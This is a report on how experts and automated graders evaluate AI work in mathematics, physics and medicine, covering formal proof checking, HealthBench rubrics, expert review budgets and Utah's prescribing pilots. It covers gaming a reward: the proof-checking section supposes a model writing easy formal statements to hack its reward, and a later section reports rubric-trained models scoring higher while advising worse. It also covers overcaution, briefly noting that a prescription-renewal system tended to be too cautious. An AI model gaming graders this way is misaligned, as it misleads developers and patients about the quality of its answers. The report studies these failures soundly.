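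Larger comparisons also support keeping experts involved. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on expert-graded solutions and found that even the best had considerable room for improvement. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that its automatic grader's scores correlated highly with those of human experts, but recommended using the grader alongside people when individual grades have to be accurate.

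Developers can also reuse experts' reports to test such graders. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned First Proof referee reports into a test with 16 proofs, 13 of them flawed, and a list of 24 known errors. Developers can run every new grader on that test without asking the referees to read the proofs again.

### Letting a computer check the proof

A proof checker can entirely replace the referee in judging correctness. In Lean, the most prominent such system, the author writes both the theorem and the proof in a formal language. A program called the kernel then verifies that every step follows from the axioms. Persuasive writing doesn't affect the result, and the kernel checks hard steps as thoroughly as easy ones.

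AI systems have used this to settle some of the most famous problems in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was produced with Claude and is 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

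They relied on four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

| Question | Answer for the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean? | Yes. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where specialists had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Yes. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same proof file |
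| Does the code prove that statement? | Yes. Two separate tools matched the theorem to Mathlib's version |
| Is the proof valid? | Yes. Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it |

The independent checkers matter because Lean's own kernel has had a soundness bug, a fault that can let a false proof through. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one checker, written in a different programming language, accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. But two days after the release, KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) noted that nobody yet understood the proof.

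### Whether the statement is the right one

Buzzard's first question still needs a mathematician to answer it. By Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The Xena post gives a two-line Lean version that looks right and compiles but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

People would soon notice that mistake, because no one could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous, because the kernel will accept the proof. A model could also exploit it to hack its reward if developers reward the model for every theorem it proves and let it write the formal statements itself. Alpöge could not have gained anything this way, because the statement of the Riemann hypothesis was fixed before the proof existed.

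Many theorems have no such ready-made statement. Axiom Math's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups. He considers the proof itself the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense for a theorem that mathematicians already accepted, because a wrong definition would probably have made the statement false and so impossible to prove.

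A paper may also come with a valid formal proof of something other than its main theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with code, and in about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. The three withdrawn papers had no Lean code and shared a sign error, which is the kind of mistake a proof checker catches.

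### When the experts' answers are wrong

Most calculations in physics have no formal proof, so graders compare the final answer with an expert's. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, with web access, correctly answered 49 of the 50 at an average cost of under $3.

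GPT-6 Astra's score was lower at first because Chandra and colleagues had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they consulted the experts who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected them, GPT-6 Astra's answers matched. A developer who had trained a model on the original solutions would have penalised it for correct answers.

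The disagreements revealed these errors, but an error shared by the model and the expert would have gone unnoticed, for example if both relied on the same faulty formula from the literature. Such shared errors are probably rare, since the answers were hard-to-guess numbers and two unrelated mistakes would seldom produce the same one. Grading only the answers also doesn't show whether the reasoning was sound, which the First Proof referees had to judge line by line.

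### Novelty, clarity and taste

A correct proof of the right statement may still not be new. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model had instead found existing papers unknown to Thomas Bloom, who maintains the database of these problems. A proof checker would have accepted the proofs in those papers, since it has no record of who proved what first. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) therefore treats novelty and significance as claims that need evidence beyond the formal proof.

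Clarity also depends on the reader. The referees of Schwartz's problem objected that none of the solutions had a diagram, which people in that field need to follow a construction. A referee of another problem said that one solution's summary was misleading, although every technical detail was correct. A mathematician hoping to reuse the idea would start with the summary, which a proof assistant's kernel would not check.

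Judging which questions are worth asking may be the hardest skill to turn into training data. Chandra and colleagues report that when they ask agents for new problems, the agents concentrate on details that physicists find uninteresting. The agents are also poor at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the original proves too hard. The researchers formed these impressions while using the agents and could not quantify them. Abouzaid and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that they had no concrete proposal for measuring whether an AI system can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

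Developers could ask mathematicians which of two conjectures is more interesting and train a reward model on their choices. But Chandra and colleagues say that physicists' shared sense of what makes a good problem is far from a consensus. Some of the disagreement among mathematicians would be label noise that more votes can't remove, as happens when physicians grade medical answers.

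## How physicians grade medical answers

Physicians often can't settle whether medical advice is right in the way mathematicians can usually settle whether a proof is right. A patient who asks about a headache mentions only part of their history, and several different replies would be acceptable. An accurate reply may still leave out the most important warning. The outcome rarely shows whether the advice was good, because most headaches go away whatever the patient does.

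Exam questions avoid this problem because each has a single correct option, and developers of early medical models relied on them heavily. Google's Med-PaLM did well on such questions, but its developers also asked physicians to rate its free-text answers. Physicians preferred a later version's answers to clinicians' answers on most of the qualities they judged, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026).

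A physician's rating applies only to the answer they read, so each new version of a model needs a new panel of physicians to rate its answers. A rubric lists what a good answer should and shouldn't contain, and an LLM judge can apply it to any number of new answers.

### A rubric for one question

Suppose a patient writes, "I forgot my warfarin last night. Should I take two tablets tonight?" Warfarin prevents blood clots, and too much of it can cause dangerous bleeding. A physician might write four criteria:

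| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Says to take only the usual dose tonight | +8 |
| Advises telling the clinic that monitors the warfarin | +5 |
| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | +4 |
| Recommends a double dose | −8 |

An answer's score is the total points for the criteria it meets, divided by the 17 positive points available. The answer "Take your usual dose tonight, not two, and tell your clinic you missed one" earns 13 points, or 76%. An answer that only recommends a double dose scores −47%. One that lists signs of bleeding and suggests calling the clinic, but never says how much to take, still earns 9 points, or 53%.

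### HealthBench

The criterion about a double dose comes from HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in May 2025. According to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), it has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points. The 262 physicians who contributed had practised in 60 countries and covered 26 specialties, and the work took 11 months. Most of the conversations are synthetic versions of patients' and clinicians' questions, not records of real consultations.

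The conversations cover seven themes: emergencies, uncertainty, missing context, health data tasks, global health, the right level of detail, and communication suited to the user's expertise. Nearly every criterion applies to only one conversation. Another 34, called consensus criteria, apply to many conversations and are backed by several physicians. One of them is whether an answer clearly states an emergency referral.

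An LLM judge, GPT-4.1, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. To check its decisions, OpenAI collected 60,896 judgements from physicians. Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so a judge that always said "met" would agree with them 77% of the time. OpenAI therefore used macro-F1 instead of simple agreement. Macro-F1 scores a judge separately on "met" and "not met" and averages the two results. Perfect agreement gives 1, and always saying "met" gives about 0.44.

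GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the check on 3,000 examples and got 0.707, compared with 0.681 for physicians judged against one another. But OpenAI's check covered only the consensus criteria, so it is less clear how accurate the judge is on the thousands of criteria that each apply to a single conversation.

Two judges can also agree with physicians about equally well and still differ in strictness. *MeditronFO* (2026) replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemma-4-31B as the judge. Gemma scored 0.698 for agreement with physicians, slightly above the physicians' own 0.672 in the same comparison. But it gave the open model gpt-oss-120b a HealthBench score 6.9 points higher than OpenAI had reported, so scores from different judges are not comparable.

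Leading models did worst on health data tasks, such as writing a clinical note. They scored only 32% on HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations.

Agnoli and colleagues used the rubrics to grade the AI Overviews above Google's search results, which many people see without asking for them. In September 2026, they entered 3,611 HealthBench questions into Google and graded 3,474 overviews. The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points. They did better on accuracy (54.2%) than on completeness (21.6%), and even on accuracy, 89% of the lost points were for missing content rather than false statements. Length partly explains the missing content, since the overviews averaged 283 words and physicians had written the rubrics for longer chat answers.

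Specific criteria also caught errors that a general one missed. When questions had a general criterion about factual errors, 93.4% of overviews passed it. But when physicians named a specific false or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of overviews made such a claim.

### Newer tests and current scores

By late 2026, HealthBench had become less useful for comparing models. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that selects and combines medical benchmarks, dropped it because the eight models in a trial run scored nearly the same. The project instead uses HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026. This test has 525 cases in which clinicians ask for help with their own work, and its scores are adjusted for answer length so that models gain less from padding.

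In November 2026, *InclusionMed* reported results for ten leading models on a scale from 0 to 100. The median score was 69.1 for communicating with patients but only 47.0 for medical calculation and 48.8 for safety and ethics. GPT-6 Astra scored highest in all three, with 82.0, 56.3 and 62.5. All ten models did worse at planning and carrying out treatment than at assessment and diagnosis. Scores varied widely in some areas, from 29.0 to 85.2 for follow-up and monitoring and from 23.0 to 70.2 in psychiatry.

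### Why physicians disagree

OpenAI's check of its judge also provided data on how often physicians disagree. It had 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion, and nearly all of them had grades from two physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Two people who each marked a random 77% of criteria as met would disagree about 35% of the time, so the physicians agreed more often than they would by chance, but not by a wide margin.

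Borgohain and Mariathas then looked for the sources of variation in the verdicts. Differences between strict and lenient physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from the individual case, how a particular physician reacted to it, or chance.

Most of the obvious explanations for disagreement among physicians accounted for little or none of it. No two specialties differed significantly in how often physicians disagreed, and removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the overall rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Value-laden wording in the criteria explained about 1% of the disagreement. A model with access to the full text of the conversation, answer and criterion predicted disagreement no better than chance, which suggests it would be hard to identify contested cases in advance and send only those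 to specialists.

Missing information mattered more. Other physicians had already tagged some of the prompts by type of uncertainty:

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Medicine has no settled answer | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Unsettled medical questions may cause little extra disagreement because physicians can agree that an answer should admit the uncertainty. When the patient's age or symptoms are missing, physicians may make different assumptions about them. Test designers could therefore reduce disagreement by supplying the missing facts, but only slightly, because these categories explained 3.4% of the variation in disagreement.

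No physician graded the same case twice, so the study can't separate lasting differences of opinion from chance. Most disputed cases have one vote on each side, so a developer who trained a model on only one of those votes would be treating one physician's opinion as the correct answer.

### Two panels and a second attempt

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, compared two panels of Chinese physicians. One panel had 90 members, 80 of them residents, and the other had 45 physicians who were more senior. Both graded 11 models' answers to the same 250 cases on 30 yes-or-no criteria per case, which gives 82,500 matched decisions. Macro-F1 between the panels averaged 0.772, higher than the figures for HealthBench, although the criteria were too different for a close comparison.

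Agreement ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 depending on which model had written the answers. The answers that divided the panels were often plausible but only implied a warning or a follow-up plan, so each physician had to decide whether that was enough.

Zheng and colleagues also used about 52,000 of the physicians' decisions to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model as a judge. Training raised its average macro-F1 against the two panels from 0.777 to 0.826, compared with 0.759 for GPT-5.1. The test answers came from models that had not supplied any training answers, but they apparently covered the same 250 cases, so the judge may be less accurate on new cases.

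Zheng and colleagues also asked physicians to answer 285 of the benchmark's cases. Other physicians graded these answers, which met about 10 of the 30 criteria, or 34%. The 11 models met between 40% and 52% of the criteria on the full benchmark, even though GPT-5.1, which graded their answers, was stricter than the physicians. But the rubrics weighted every criterion equally and had no extra penalty for unsafe advice, so long answers that touched on many topics had an advantage. The models met 60.2% of the generic criteria, such as those about disclaimers, but 38.8% of those about the clinical details of a case.

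Physicians scored higher than all 19 models in *MedRealMM* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that deducts points for mistakes. It uses 5,620 real consultations from JD Health, a Chinese online healthcare company, including photographs and test results that patients uploaded. Each model had to write the physician's next reply, and the comparison was with the physicians who handled the original consultations. Two Claude models met more of the positive criteria than the physicians but also made more of the penalized mistakes. The largest gap was in history taking, where a physician asks questions before giving advice. The physicians scored about 70 on these cases, and every model scored below 50.

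The rubrics may have favoured the original physicians, because a language model drafted each one with access to the physician's reply. Other physicians then revised the drafts to remove criteria that matched that reply too closely.

The original physicians also had little time, since the platform expects a reply within about 20 seconds. Zhou and colleagues therefore collected a second set of answers to 200 cases from physicians who had plenty of time and access to reference materials. These answers scored 60.1, compared with 50.3 for the original replies and 50.7 for the best model, Claude Opus 4.7. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of time from that of the references, but it shows that matching physicians' everyday replies is a much lower standard than matching their careful work.

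The choice of grader mattered almost as much. On another 200 cases, a panel of physicians scored Claude Opus 4.7's answers 59.5 on average, while three LLM judges scored them between 49.3 and 52.7. The physicians were more willing to give credit for positive criteria. Comparing physicians with models is therefore fair only if the same graders score both.

### Turning a rubric into a reward

Developers can also use rubrics for training. An LLM judge checks each of the policy's answers against the criteria, and the resulting score replaces the reward model's score in reinforcement learning.

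The main obstacle is cost, because a rubric written for one conversation can't be used for the next. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) tried to make physicians' criteria reusable. They used software to group the HealthBench criteria for health data tasks by similar meaning, then worked with experts to condense the groups into 29 general criteria. One is that an answer should not invent clinical information.

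For each prompt, a language model picks the relevant criteria, about 11 or 12 on average. The reward is

reward = (positive criteria met − negative criteria met) / number of criteria picked

If the model picks ten criteria and an answer meets seven positive ones and one negative one, the reward is 0.6. Picking relevant criteria is essential because some are wrong for most patients. One of the 29, for example, is that the answer should provide a combination therapy. A Qwen model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.345 on health data tasks when trained with only the relevant criteria, and 0.051 when trained with all 29.

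Yang and colleagues graded the trained models with the physicians' original rubrics rather than their own 29 criteria. Their method scored 0.345, compared with 0.321 for training on rubrics written by GPT-4.1 and 0.278 for training on a single general instruction. They report that the method was competitive with training on the physicians' rubrics. It also did better than the alternatives on a Chinese benchmark with different criteria.

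In one example, a user asked a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to rewrite details about a child's ear infection as a clinical note. Before training, the model added examination findings the user hadn't mentioned, such as a bulging eardrum, and scored −0.25. After training, it kept to the facts it was given and scored 0.82.

The reward may not account for all of these gains. During training, the model's prompt also included the relevant criteria, and GPT-5 gave better answers with such prompts even without further training.

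### Learning the rubric instead of the medicine

A model trained on a rubric may learn to score higher without giving better advice, a risk Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Their trained model's answers became shorter, which rules out simple padding, but all the tests they ran relied on rubrics.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical prompts, then asked three leading models to compare its answers with the original model's, both with and without the rubric. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a 7-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness and 2.91 points lower for conciseness.

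A better judge during training solved only part of the problem. As the judge, GPT-4o-mini often gave credit for criteria that an answer only partly met. By the end of training, all three leading models rejected 65% of the credits the policy had newly earned, up from 39% at the start. With a stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%, but the preference for the original model came from that run. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the rubrics, because about 90% of the points were for including something and only 9% for being correct or avoiding something.

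*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces much of the damage to adding up the points, because easy points can then make up for a missing decision, as with the evasive answer about warfarin that earned 53%. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and measured its coverage, which is its score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria, and its appropriateness, which is its score on the consensus criteria.

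| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of the points | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum of the points, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with conditions for failure | 35.0 | 36.8 |

When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the model trained on the sum replied with about 10,900 characters. The answer failed both consensus criteria for the case, including one against burying a referral in verbose text.

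Shorter answers barely helped, so length alone did not explain the drop in appropriateness. Grouping the criteria helped more. In the warfarin example, one group could contain the two criteria about the dose, worth 16 points, and another the two about the clinic and bleeding, worth 9. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. The evasive answer then scores 9 out of 25, or 36%, while the answer that gives the correct dose scores 64%.

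Even the best of these rewards left appropriateness well below the original model's level. Training a model to imitate example answers from the same dataset worked better, raising appropriateness to 66.3 and the HealthBench score by 9.1 points. But this model lost 5.7 points on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions with an answer key. The model trained on the sum of the points lost 2.6, and the one trained on the rewritten groups stayed level. So in these experiments, reinforcement learning on rubrics changed what the model included in its answers without adding to its medical knowledge.

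An automated system generated the training rubrics in both studies, so physicians' own criteria might do less harm. The problem would probably remain, though, since about three quarters of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics is also for including something. LLM judges scored all the answers, so the studies show a conflict between two ways of grading rather than harm to patients.

### From panels to patients

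A panel of physicians grades a written answer to a written case, but the benefit to a patient also depends on whether someone reads, understands and acts on the answer. A 2026 discussion paper from the US Food and Drug Administration therefore proposes testing medical devices that use generative AI in the way people will use them, rather than only testing the underlying model.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes such a test at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. A tool called AI Consult checked clinicians' records at key points, such as when they entered a diagnosis or a treatment, and warned them of possible errors. The study compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without access to the tool. Independent physicians who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI Consult. But the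 outcomes patients reported in routine follow-up calls did not differ significantly between the groups.

The tool may still have helped some patients. Many people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so a benefit to the few whose treatment changed could be too small to detect. The tool may have improved the records more than the care, since it read the same records that the physicians later graded.

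*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a general difficulty in designing trials. Researchers can link an error in a record to an AI tool fairly easily. Deaths matter far more, but they have so many other causes that a trial needs careful controls to detect the tool's effect.

The Nairobi study also can't show what happens when patients consult a chatbot on their own, because a clinician made the final decision at every visit. None of the five current benchmarks in *InclusionMed* mainly tests help for patients and the public either. Yet more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about their health, according to Borgohain and Mariathas.

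## Deciding what experts should review

No panel of physicians could read every health answer that ChatGPT gives, and even a small service has too few experts to check all its answers. Suppose a medical chatbot gives 10,000 answers a week, and a physician who charges $100 an hour needs ten minutes to check each one. Checking them all would cost about $167,000 a week. With a weekly budget of $3,300, the developer can pay for about 200 checks and has to decide which answers the physicians see.

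### Ways to pick a case

The simplest method is a random audit. Every answer has the same chance of selection, so the share of errors in the sample is a fair estimate of the overall share, including errors of kinds that nobody expected. But if 4% of answers are wrong, experts who check 200 at random will find only about eight errors. Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026) describe the same difficulty at Google, where offensive ads are rare and human labels are expensive.

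User complaints point more directly to failures. But a patient who gets the wrong dose seldom knows it, just as the simulated customers in Kongsilp's experiment thanked a model that had failed them. Complaints are more useful from someone who can recognize the error. In Utah's pilots of AI prescription renewals, pharmacists can refer any renewal to a physician, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

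A developer can also route cases by uncertainty. An LLM judge estimates the probability that each answer is acceptable, and physicians review the answers with estimates closest to 50%, or those on which an ensemble disagrees most. Fixed rules can also select cases. Utah's renewal systems must refer a case to a physician when its complexity exceeds agreed thresholds or when the patient's information conflicts. Neither approach catches errors in cases that look ordinary and easy.

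Disagreement between graders can also help decide which answers experts should review. Two inexpensive graders assess every answer, and a specialist sees only those on which they differ. Comparing graders can even reveal experts' mistakes, as it did with the physics problems in *TheoPhysEval*. But graders trained on similar text may make the same error, and another specialist's vote would not settle some disagreements, including many of those between the HealthBench physicians.

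### Errors made with confidence

Suppose the LLM judge is confident about 9,000 of the chatbot's 10,000 weekly answers and unsure about the other 1,000. The chatbot gets 2% of the confident group wrong (180 answers), perhaps because it and the judge both learned an outdated guideline. It gets 20% of the uncertain group wrong (200 answers).

Then an update to the chatbot raises the error rate in the confident group to 10%, and the judge doesn't notice. The table gives the average number of errors that 200 checks would find:

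| How physicians spend 200 checks | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| All on uncertain answers | 40 | 40 |
| All at random | 8 | 22 |
| 150 on uncertain answers, 50 on random confident ones | 31 | 35 |

The first plan finds the most errors in both weeks. But total errors have nearly tripled, from 380 to 1,100, and the physicians' results look the same. Training on those results would not help with the new errors, since the physicians would never label any of them.

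The mixed plan finds about nine fewer errors a week, but its random checks may reveal the change. If the developer investigates whenever the 50 random checks turn up at least four errors, the developer has a 75% chance of catching the problem in the first week. In an ordinary week, the chance of a false alarm is about 2%.

The developer has to weight the results to estimate the overall error rate. If physicians find 30 errors in the 150 uncertain answers and one in the 50 confident ones, the raw rate is 31 in 200, or 15.5%. Applying each group's rate to all 1,000 uncertain and 9,000 confident answers gives 200 + 180 errors in 10,000, or 3.8%. A single week's estimate for the confident group is very rough, because the true rate could be from almost zero to about 11% when reviewers find one error in 50. After ten weeks with the same error rate, the range narrows to about 1% to 4%.

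A developer who mainly wants training examples can have experts spend more time on uncertain cases, while one deciding whether to release a model needs more random checks. OpenAI's expert testers noticed that GPT-4o was behaving oddly because they could try whatever they liked, so a developer may also want to leave some of the experts' hours unassigned.

### Google's expert labels for ads

In August 2025, Google Research (2025) published a method for getting more from a few expert labels. The task was to decide whether an ad breaks a safety policy. The method works in rounds:

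1. A language model labels a large collection of ads, working from a description of the policy.
2. Software groups similar ads and looks for pairs that are close together but have opposite labels. These lie near the decision boundary, where the model switches from one label to the other.
3. Experts label the pairs. Some of their labels test the model and the rest train it.
4. The cycle repeats until the model agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with one another, or stops improving.

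Google measured agreement with Cohen's kappa. It is sensible to stop once the model agrees with the experts as much as they agree with one another, because a higher score may only mean that the model has learned one expert's habits.

*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (joejoe1313, 2025) describes experiments that replaced about 100,000 crowdsourced labels with about 250 to 450 expert labels, collected over five or six rounds. A 3.25-billion-parameter model agreed with the experts 55% to 65% better when trained on the expert labels than when trained on the crowdsourced ones. A 1.8-billion-parameter model did only about as well as it had with the crowdsourced labels, according to the technology site kocpc.

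The reduction in these experiments was therefore about 220- to 400-fold. The 10,000-fold figure in the title is the largest reduction in Google's production systems. With 450 expert labels, the method saves money only if an expert label costs less than about 220 times as much as a crowdsourced one. The "55% to 65% better" figure is a relative gain, so a rise in kappa from 0.30 to 0.48 would be a 60% improvement and still leave a lot of disagreement.

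Google changed both who labelled the ads and how the ads were chosen, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed. Having experts label the same number of random ads would separate the two effects. The ads Google chose would probably still give better results, because about 95% of all the ads were harmless and a random sample of 450 would contain only about 22 harmful ones.

Searching near the boundary also misses errors the model makes confidently. If a new type of scam appears and the model labels every example harmless, no close pair has opposite labels, so the experts never see an example of the scam. If the test examples also come from near the boundary, the kappa score will not reflect these errors.

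It is unclear how well the method would carry over from classification to open-ended chat. An ad needs only one label, but a chat answer can be accurate and still be incomplete or hard to follow. Old ad labels also remain useful as the classifier improves, because the ads stay the same, whereas a chatbot's answers change with every round of training.

### Choosing the expert as well as the case

A developer with several kinds of annotator must also decide whom to ask. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose the conversation and the annotator together. They give each annotator a reliability, r, for each type of question, and multiply the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry formula by it. An annotator with a high r therefore picks the better answer more often. The information in a label becomes

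information = r² × p(1 − p) × d²

where d is again the difference in a feature, and p now depends on r. At each step, the method considers every combination of conversation and annotator and requests the label that would most increase the determinant used in D-optimal design.

The table compares an ordinary annotator with a specialist who is twice as reliable, for d = 1:

| | Reward difference of 0.5 | Reward difference of 2 |
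|---|---|---|
| Ordinary annotator (r = 1) | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Specialist (r = 2) | 0.79 | 0.07 |

The specialist's label is worth more than three ordinary labels for the close comparison, but less than one for the lopsided comparison. For the lopsided comparison, the specialist would pick the better answer 98% of the time, so the choice reveals little about how much better that answer is. The ordinary annotator would pick it 88% of the time, and the occasional mistakes help to show the size of the gap.

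Liu and colleagues prove that the most reliable annotator is not always the most informative. They conclude that developers shouldn't rely only on lawyers to compare answers about law. This follows if non-lawyers judge by the same standard as lawyers but make more random mistakes. However, most non-lawyers may prefer a wrong legal answer when it is persuasive. Their formula can't describe this, because it gives even an annotator with a reliability of zero a 50% chance of picking the better answer.

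In a simulation with 1,000 labels, choosing conversations helped more than choosing annotators, and choosing both worked best. The researchers then used 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, sorting the annotators into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics. Each method selected 5,000 labels to train a reward model, which then picked the best of two to four answers to each question. The picked answers had an average human rating of 69.7 out of 100 when the method chose both, 69.3 when it chose only annotators, 68.7 when it selected at random and 68.4 when it chose only conversations. With larger batches, choosing both beat random selection by only 0.5 points.

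These gains are small, and PRISM's annotators were members of the public rather than specialists. The method also requires an estimate of each group's reliability, which the researchers made from existing ratings. A company without such ratings would have to use some of its labels to find out how reliable each group is.

Few tests of routing have used real specialists. Google used experts but had no comparison group of experts labelling random ads. The physicians and mathematicians in the earlier studies mostly graded whatever the researchers gave them. A direct test would have the same specialists work equal hours under each routing rule, train a model on each set of judgements, and have a separate panel grade the results.

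### The market for expert labour

A routing rule that tracks reliability needs the same people to label many cases. The market for expert labour often makes that difficult.

One of its largest companies is Mercor, which pays doctors, lawyers and other professionals to train AI and was valued at $10 billion in October 2025, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times article republished by The Star, reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day.

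Advertised rates can be high. *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (InvestmentNews, 2026) describes a Mercor listing that offered financial advisers $90 to $150 an hour to audit how a model builds portfolios, assesses risk and plans retirement withdrawals. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) also reports rates of $100 an hour or more. But $4 million a day shared among 30,000 people is about $133 each, so the average contractor either works little more than an hour a day at such rates or earns much less per hour.

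Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next*, an investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine, describes laid-off lawyers, history PhDs and scientists doing this work, according to beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*. A Chinese version, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), follows a former content marketer it calls Katya. An AI interviewed her for Mercor, and she had to accept monitoring software on her computer. She joined hundreds of people writing chatbot questions, ideal answers and detailed lists of criteria for those answers. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the results.

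The project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor said it was cancelled. Her next offer was to assess chatbot conversations, with an induction call on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed. She was afraid that this job would vanish too, so she worked until she had to sleep. According to Wilkins, in *Short Changed*, Mercor has also scrapped thousands of contracts and restarted the work at much lower pay.

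Managers never told Katya whose model she was training or what the project was for. Such secrecy probably makes the data worse. The ideal answer to a question about a lease is different for a tenant and a property lawyer, so an annotator who doesn't know the audience has to guess. Most of the workers in the investigation asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation, and people with that fear have little reason to object to a bad rubric. Short projects also end before a developer can learn which annotators are reliable. Outside researchers can't easily measure these effects because the companies keep the data secret too.

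### Utah's prescribing pilot

In Utah, physicians review the work of an AI system that treats real patients, and they check fewer cases as evidence accumulates. Nolla Health's app can issue first prescriptions for acne to adults in the state. It chooses among approved skin treatments on the basis of photographs and structured medical information. The company's schedule, as described in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), has three stages:

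| Stage | What physicians review |
|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Every prescription, before the patient receives it |
| A stage covering 500 patients | Prescriptions already issued, in daily reviews |
| After that | A sample of issued prescriptions, every week |

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a pilot of this kind can apply to move beyond full review only if physicians have also agreed with at least 95% of its decisions and it has missed no "hard stops" across hundreds of cases. Hard stops are automatic rules that block or refer certain patients, such as those who are pregnant or have severe acne.

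The state's and the company's accounts differ in some details. The state describes two independent physicians approving every early prescription, followed by weekly reviews and then monthly audits of at least 10% of cases. The company describes one physician and shorter intervals.

A few hundred reviews can rule out common errors but not rare ones. If 3% of prescriptions were harmful, there would be only about a 5% chance of finding none in 100. If only one in 1,000 were harmful, physicians would have a 61% chance of seeing none among 500 patients. Later sampling can easily miss rare errors too. If five harmful prescriptions go out in a month, a 10% random sample has only a 41% chance of including any of them. So it matters that Utah also requires immediate review of every reported harm or clinical disagreement, and lets patients ask for a physician at any time.

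The agreement threshold is also less demanding than it may appear. Nolla says that clinicians already agree with more than 96% of the system's recommendations. Physicians who see a recommendation before deciding may accept a reasonable choice that they wouldn't have made themselves. A high rate of agreement also doesn't show how serious the remaining disagreements are. In Utah's earlier pilot of prescription renewals, run by the company Doctronic, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another, according to state slides. The state therefore also examined each disagreement. It judged the risks generally mild and found that the system tended to be too cautious.

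The renewal pilot also shows why it matters whether reviews are counted in total or for each group of drugs. Doctronic could originally move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total, when a group that made up 2% of renewals would have had only about five reviews. The revised agreement requires 250 for each group. After that, physicians review a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The state's medical board had pressed for better supervision, and 11 of its 14 members signed a letter of concern in April 2026, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

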